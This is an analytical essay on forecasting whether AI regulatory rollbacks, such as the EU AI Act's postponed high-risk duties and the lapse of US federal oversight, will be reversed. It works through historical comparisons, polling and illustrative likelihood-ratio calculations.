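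Also in January 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that Americans would continue to have very little protection from the risks of generative AI, and that much of the world might look to Europe for leadership. He was mostly right about Congress, which passed only one such protection that year, the Take It Down Act. But the year's main law on frontier models came from California, while Europe was preparing to postpone its own rules.

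## Judging whether an AI governance setback will last

Mean reversion requires a long-run level to return to, and AI rules have hardly had time to establish one. The duty to report large training runs to the US government lasted only from October 2023 to January 2025. Neither the EU's duties for high-risk systems nor California's SB 1047 has ever taken effect. People who expect these rules to come back can't point to decades of normal operation that voters, officials and companies remember.

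As with democracy, the choice of period changes the forecast. Companies and universities built AI for about seventy years with almost no AI-specific rules, so over that period the burst of rule-making in 2023 was the exception. If we count only from 2023, the number of AI laws has risen despite the setbacks. If we compare AI with medicines, banks and nuclear power, which nearly every rich country now regulates heavily, AI will probably face strict rules eventually. To choose between these forecasts, a forecaster can look at what happened to other rules after governments weakened them.

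### After other rollbacks

| Rollback | What happened next |
|---|---|
| The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lost a sixth of its staff, 1980–83 | It was back above its old size by 1987 |
| The EPA dropped its methane limits for oil and gas companies, 2020 | Congress restored them in June 2021 |
| Germany extended the lives of its nuclear plants, 2010 | It reversed the extension in 2011, after the Fukushima accident |
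| Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation, 2000 | Congress regulated most of them in 2010, after the financial crisis |
| Congress let commercial and investment banks merge, 1999 | Congress never reversed this, but in 2010 it limited banks' trading for their own profit |
| Congress exempted many mid-sized banks from the strictest rules, 2018 | Congress did not restore the rules after one of those banks, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023 |
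| Congress freed dietary supplements from approval before sale, 1994 | The exemption still stands, though since 2006 makers have had to report serious harms |

Governments largely reversed four of the seven rollbacks within ten years. These are well-known cases, so four in seven is not a base rate, but comparing them is still useful. Both EPA decisions came from the executive branch, and both reversals were fairly quick. The EPA's head resigned in 1983 during a congressional investigation, and President Reagan brought back its first head, William Ruckelshaus, to repair the agency. The methane limits returned because Democrats had won Congress and could use a procedure that lets a simple majority cancel a recent agency rule.

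Of the four American rollbacks that Congress passed as laws, only one was largely undone, and that took the worst financial crisis since the 1930s. Laws are harder to change than orders, and companies that build a business on a looser law will defend it. Disasters helped reverse rollbacks in Germany and in derivatives regulation, but the failure of Silicon Valley Bank was not enough to bring about a reversal.

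Biden's executive order has a closer parallel in the rule that denies American aid to foreign groups that provide or promote abortion. Since Reagan introduced it in 1984, the White House has changed party six times, and each new president reversed the predecessor's position within nine days. Presidents can therefore revoke and restore an order repeatedly, and quickly each time. But the parties have held fixed and opposite views on abortion for decades, which isn't yet true of AI.

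Rates of democratic recovery are a poor guide to whether AI governance will recover from a setback. Nord counted U-turns after 52% of democratic declines since 1900, but many of those countries were returning to parties, courts and election rules that people had lived with for years. V-Dem's score also shows when a country is back near its old level of democracy, and AI governance has no equivalent. Two cautions from the research on democracies still apply: quick recoveries enter the record before failures do, and real recoveries do not always last.

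### Reasons to expect a recovery

Public opinion is the most obvious force that could restore AI rules after a setback. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre. Of those polled, 64% think AI is developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. About eight in ten say keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

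People can worry about AI in general without noticing that a particular rule has gone. Wlezien found that Americans responded to changes in defence spending but hardly to changes in individual social programmes, and a reporting duty for training runs gets even less attention. Politicians also have little to gain from the issue so far. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

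Elections may be changing that. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six races in which it spent money in the November midterms. It also cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress. But larger shares named corruption or the cost of living, and Hiscott and Hendrycks say it is unclear how much AI affected the results. A committee can also pick candidates who would have won anyway, and voters angry about a data centre's demand for electricity don't necessarily want tests of frontier models.

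The makeup of Congress is a better measure. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic AI risk seriously, and thinks that some congressional action in 2027 is achievable. Even if all 42 senators voted for a strong bill, it would be 18 votes short of the 60 it would probably need and 25 short of overriding a veto. The count is rough, because Amram had the AI model Claude grade the statements and then checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. Some members who have made no such statement would also vote yes, and some who have would vote no.

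Incidents can help when a law is already in place. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission could ask because the AI Act already covers those companies. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so the same incidents have so far created no federal duty.

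American states have meanwhile filled part of the gap. Levy (2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*) reported in June that Illinois and other states were pressing ahead with AI regulation despite the president's warning. In July, Illinois passed a safety law modelled on those of California and New York. The legal scholar David Rubenstein (2026, *The Myth of Inevitability*) argues that states have a political opening and a moral duty to act if Congress does not. However, Congress could still pre-empt such laws.

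### Reasons to expect a lasting loss

Donald Trump is the most powerful person to argue that rivalry with China rules out a slowdown. The rivalry will probably last for decades, so this obstacle won't fade by itself. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half of Americans put a high priority on competing with China, far fewer than want AI kept under human control. China also regulates AI. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for generative AI services offered to the public, though its main concern is political content. The rivalry is a much better argument against a long pause than against reporting or testing, which take a company little time.

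When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed his state's AI law, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The signing shows that the industry doesn't always win. The largest companies are also divided, and several now ask for federal rules. Lobbying may therefore do more to weaken laws than to stop them, as happened when New York's governor negotiated a weaker version of the RAISE Act.

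The loss of staff could outlast any change of policy. In February 2025, after news outlets reported that the agency housing the US AI Safety Institute might dismiss up to 500 people, Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned that this would badly damage the government's ability to study AI safety. The institute survived under its new name and still tests models, and the EPA's record shows that an agency can rehire within a few years, although the new staff may have less experience. But knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly, so a new tester may catch up faster than a new nuclear inspector, if the government can compete with AI companies' salaries.

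### What a delay costs even if the rule returns

The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when its duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. If companies launched 100 new hiring systems a month, the 16-month postponement would exempt 1,600 systems that would otherwise have faced those duties, many of them permanently. A delay also has permanent effects when companies release models for anyone to download, since nobody can recall the copies.

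AI also keeps advancing while institutions recover. Suppose the regulator whose rating fell from 80 to 60 needs an 80 to supervise its industry, and that requirement rises by 5 points a year. If the regulator takes four years to get back to 80, it will then need 100, so it will still be 20 points short even though its rating has fully recovered. A restored rule can also be out of date. If a president brought back Biden's reporting threshold, it would cover a different set of models than it did originally, because training runs have grown and developers now get more capability from each operation.

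Some delays in AI governance are useful. Without technical standards to follow in August 2026, some companies would have spent money on the wrong safeguards. The harm a delay does depends on what governments do with the time, so a commentary in Fortune (2026) overstates the danger when it says that every day lost is a threat to humanity.

### A procedure

1. Name the variable and its earlier level. Nobody can score "AI governance", but anyone can check whether a binding federal duty to test frontier models exists.
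2. Find the force that would restore the earlier level, and check that it still works by counting votes, dates and budgets.
3. List what somebody must rebuild, such as standards, staff or reporting systems, and how long each will take.
4. Give each hypothesis a probability, starting from the closest reference class.
5. Write down in advance some dated observations that would change the forecast, and estimate how likely each one is under either hypothesis. The ratio of those two chances is the likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds as in the urn experiments.

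If an AI system does the last step, a person should still check its likelihood ratios, because they are calculated from conditional forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts, such as how likely another delay would be if the standards were late, among the remaining challenges.

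All the likelihood ratios below are illustrative.

### The postponed EU duties

The question is whether the duties for standalone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will apply on 2 December 2027 largely as the 2024 Act set them out, or whether the EU will postpone them again or cut them heavily before then. The Act had promised these duties, but they had not taken effect before the setback.

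The duties will begin on the scheduled date unless the EU amends the law again, so the setback ends by default. The last postponement took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, another would have to be proposed by late March 2027 to take effect in time. But the EU can move faster. In 2025 it postponed rules on companies' sustainability reporting in less than two months.

The main remaining task is to finish the missing standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, says that the Commission requested them from Europe's standards bodies in 2023 and that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. National authorities also have to be ready. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much, complains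 that the amendment was cosmetic and only bought time (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). If she is right, the pressure that caused the first delay is still there.

Three other EU laws that legislators postponed before they applied make a small reference class. One, the medical devices regulation, took effect on its new date in 2021, although the EU later gave older devices extra years. The other two are the deforestation law and the law on companies' responsibility for abuses in their supply chains. The EU postponed both a second time and also narrowed the supply-chain law. Extending the earlier rule of thumb for events that have never happened gives a 40% chance that a postponed law keeps its new date, from (1 + 1)/(3 + 2).

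The Commission is drafting a form for assessing a system's effects on people's rights, one of the December 2027 duties, and Uuk reports that it will take comments until 15 January. Officials would probably do this even if a delay were coming, so it is weak evidence against one.

| Evidence so far | Chance if the duties apply on time | Chance if they do not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one standard published by October 2026 | 50% | 80% | 0.625 |
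| Commission drafting forms for the new date | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

A probability of 40% means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. Multiplying by the two ratios gives odds of 0.667 × 0.625 × 1.2 = 0.5, or a probability of 33%. The result depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who thinks the other laws are poor comparisons and starts at 60% would end at 53%.

The next useful date is 31 March 2027. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the Commission will have proposed no further delay or cut by then if the duties are going to apply on time, and a 45% chance if they are not. If it has made no such proposal, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability of on-time application rises to 50%. If it has made one, the ratio is 10/55, or 0.18, and the probability falls to 8%. The forecast gives a 60% chance of no proposal, and 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 8% is about 33%, the starting figure. This is a good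 check on any set of ratios, because if every possible observation would move the forecast in the same direction, the forecaster should have moved it already.

Suppose the Commission proposes nothing by March. Suppose also that the standards bodies have a 60% chance of publishing most of the standards by 30 June if the duties will apply on time, and a 20% chance if they won't. Publication would then raise the probability that the duties apply on time from 50% to 75%, and its absence would lower it to 33%. The 60% and 20% estimates have to assume that no proposal has appeared, because the Commission used late standards to justify the first delay, so the two signs are closely linked.

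### Live forecasts of American law

For the United States, forecasting platforms offer ready-made starting points. The most recent available values are several months old:

| Question | Platform | Probability | Date of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | Metaculus | 21% | July 2026 |
| The same question | Manifold | 26% | May 2026 |
| A bill regulating AI becomes law by 1 January 2027 | Kalshi | 17% | June 2026 |
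| Federal law overrides state AI rules by 3 January 2027 | Manifold | 24% | March 2026 |
| Federal mandate for AI safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | 35% | August 2025 |

The first value comes from Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which had 820 forecasters. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* counts only measures that impose at least one new safety requirement on a private company, so a voluntary framework does not count. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* shows the price from Kalshi, a betting exchange. Traders had staked only about $7,100 on it in total, so the price may reflect just a few people's views. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* counts even a law that overrides only some kinds of state AI rules.

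The forecasts for 2026 should be much lower by now if nothing has met their conditions. A 21% chance spread evenly over six months shrinks to about 3% with 26 days left. Congress often passes large bills in December, so the right figure may be somewhat higher.

### Federal oversight in the United States

The last forecast in the table is the useful one for judging whether federal oversight will return. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) defines the event as a federal law, regulation or executive order that requires safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends. The closest earlier baseline is Biden's reporting requirement.

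Unlike the EU's duties, this oversight will return only if Trump or Congress acts, and Trump could veto a new law. The US government still tests models that companies volunteer, so less needs rebuilding than in Europe.

A forecaster who starts at 35%, or odds of 0.54, could then adjust for Trump's voluntary framework, the Democrats' midterm victory and a draft bill by Senate negotiators. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would make AI companies responsible for preventing harm, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state laws.

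| Evidence since August 2025 | Chance if a mandate comes by January 2029 | Chance if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's new order stays voluntary | 60% | 75% | 0.8 |
| Democrats win both chambers | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Senators draft a power to block models | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |

The odds become 0.54 × 0.8 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.78, a probability of 44%. If public worry about AI contributed to both the draft and the election result, the probability should be a little lower.

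The forecast also depends on the horizon. In the 56% of cases where no mandate has arrived by January 2029, suppose the White House has a 50% chance of changing party and a new president has a 60% chance of issuing a binding order within a year. That adds 0.56 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 17 percentage points, and raises the chance of a mandate by January 2030 to 61%. A later president of the other party could revoke that order on their first day, so anyone who needs oversight to last should forecast the chance of a law separately.

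New bills are a poor signal because members of Congress would introduce them whether or not one was going to pass. They had introduced dozens by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A Senate vote is much better evidence. Suppose the chance that the Senate passes a bill with binding safety checks by the end of 2027 is 50% if a mandate is coming and 5% if it is not. Passage would multiply the odds of a mandate by 10 and raise the forecast from 44% to 89%, while no passage by then would lower it to 29%.

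The end of 2027 is a sensible deadline because elections crowd out legislation. In mid-September, seven weeks before the midterms, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the vote had essentially gone. Members will face the same problem in 2028, when the presidency will also be at stake.
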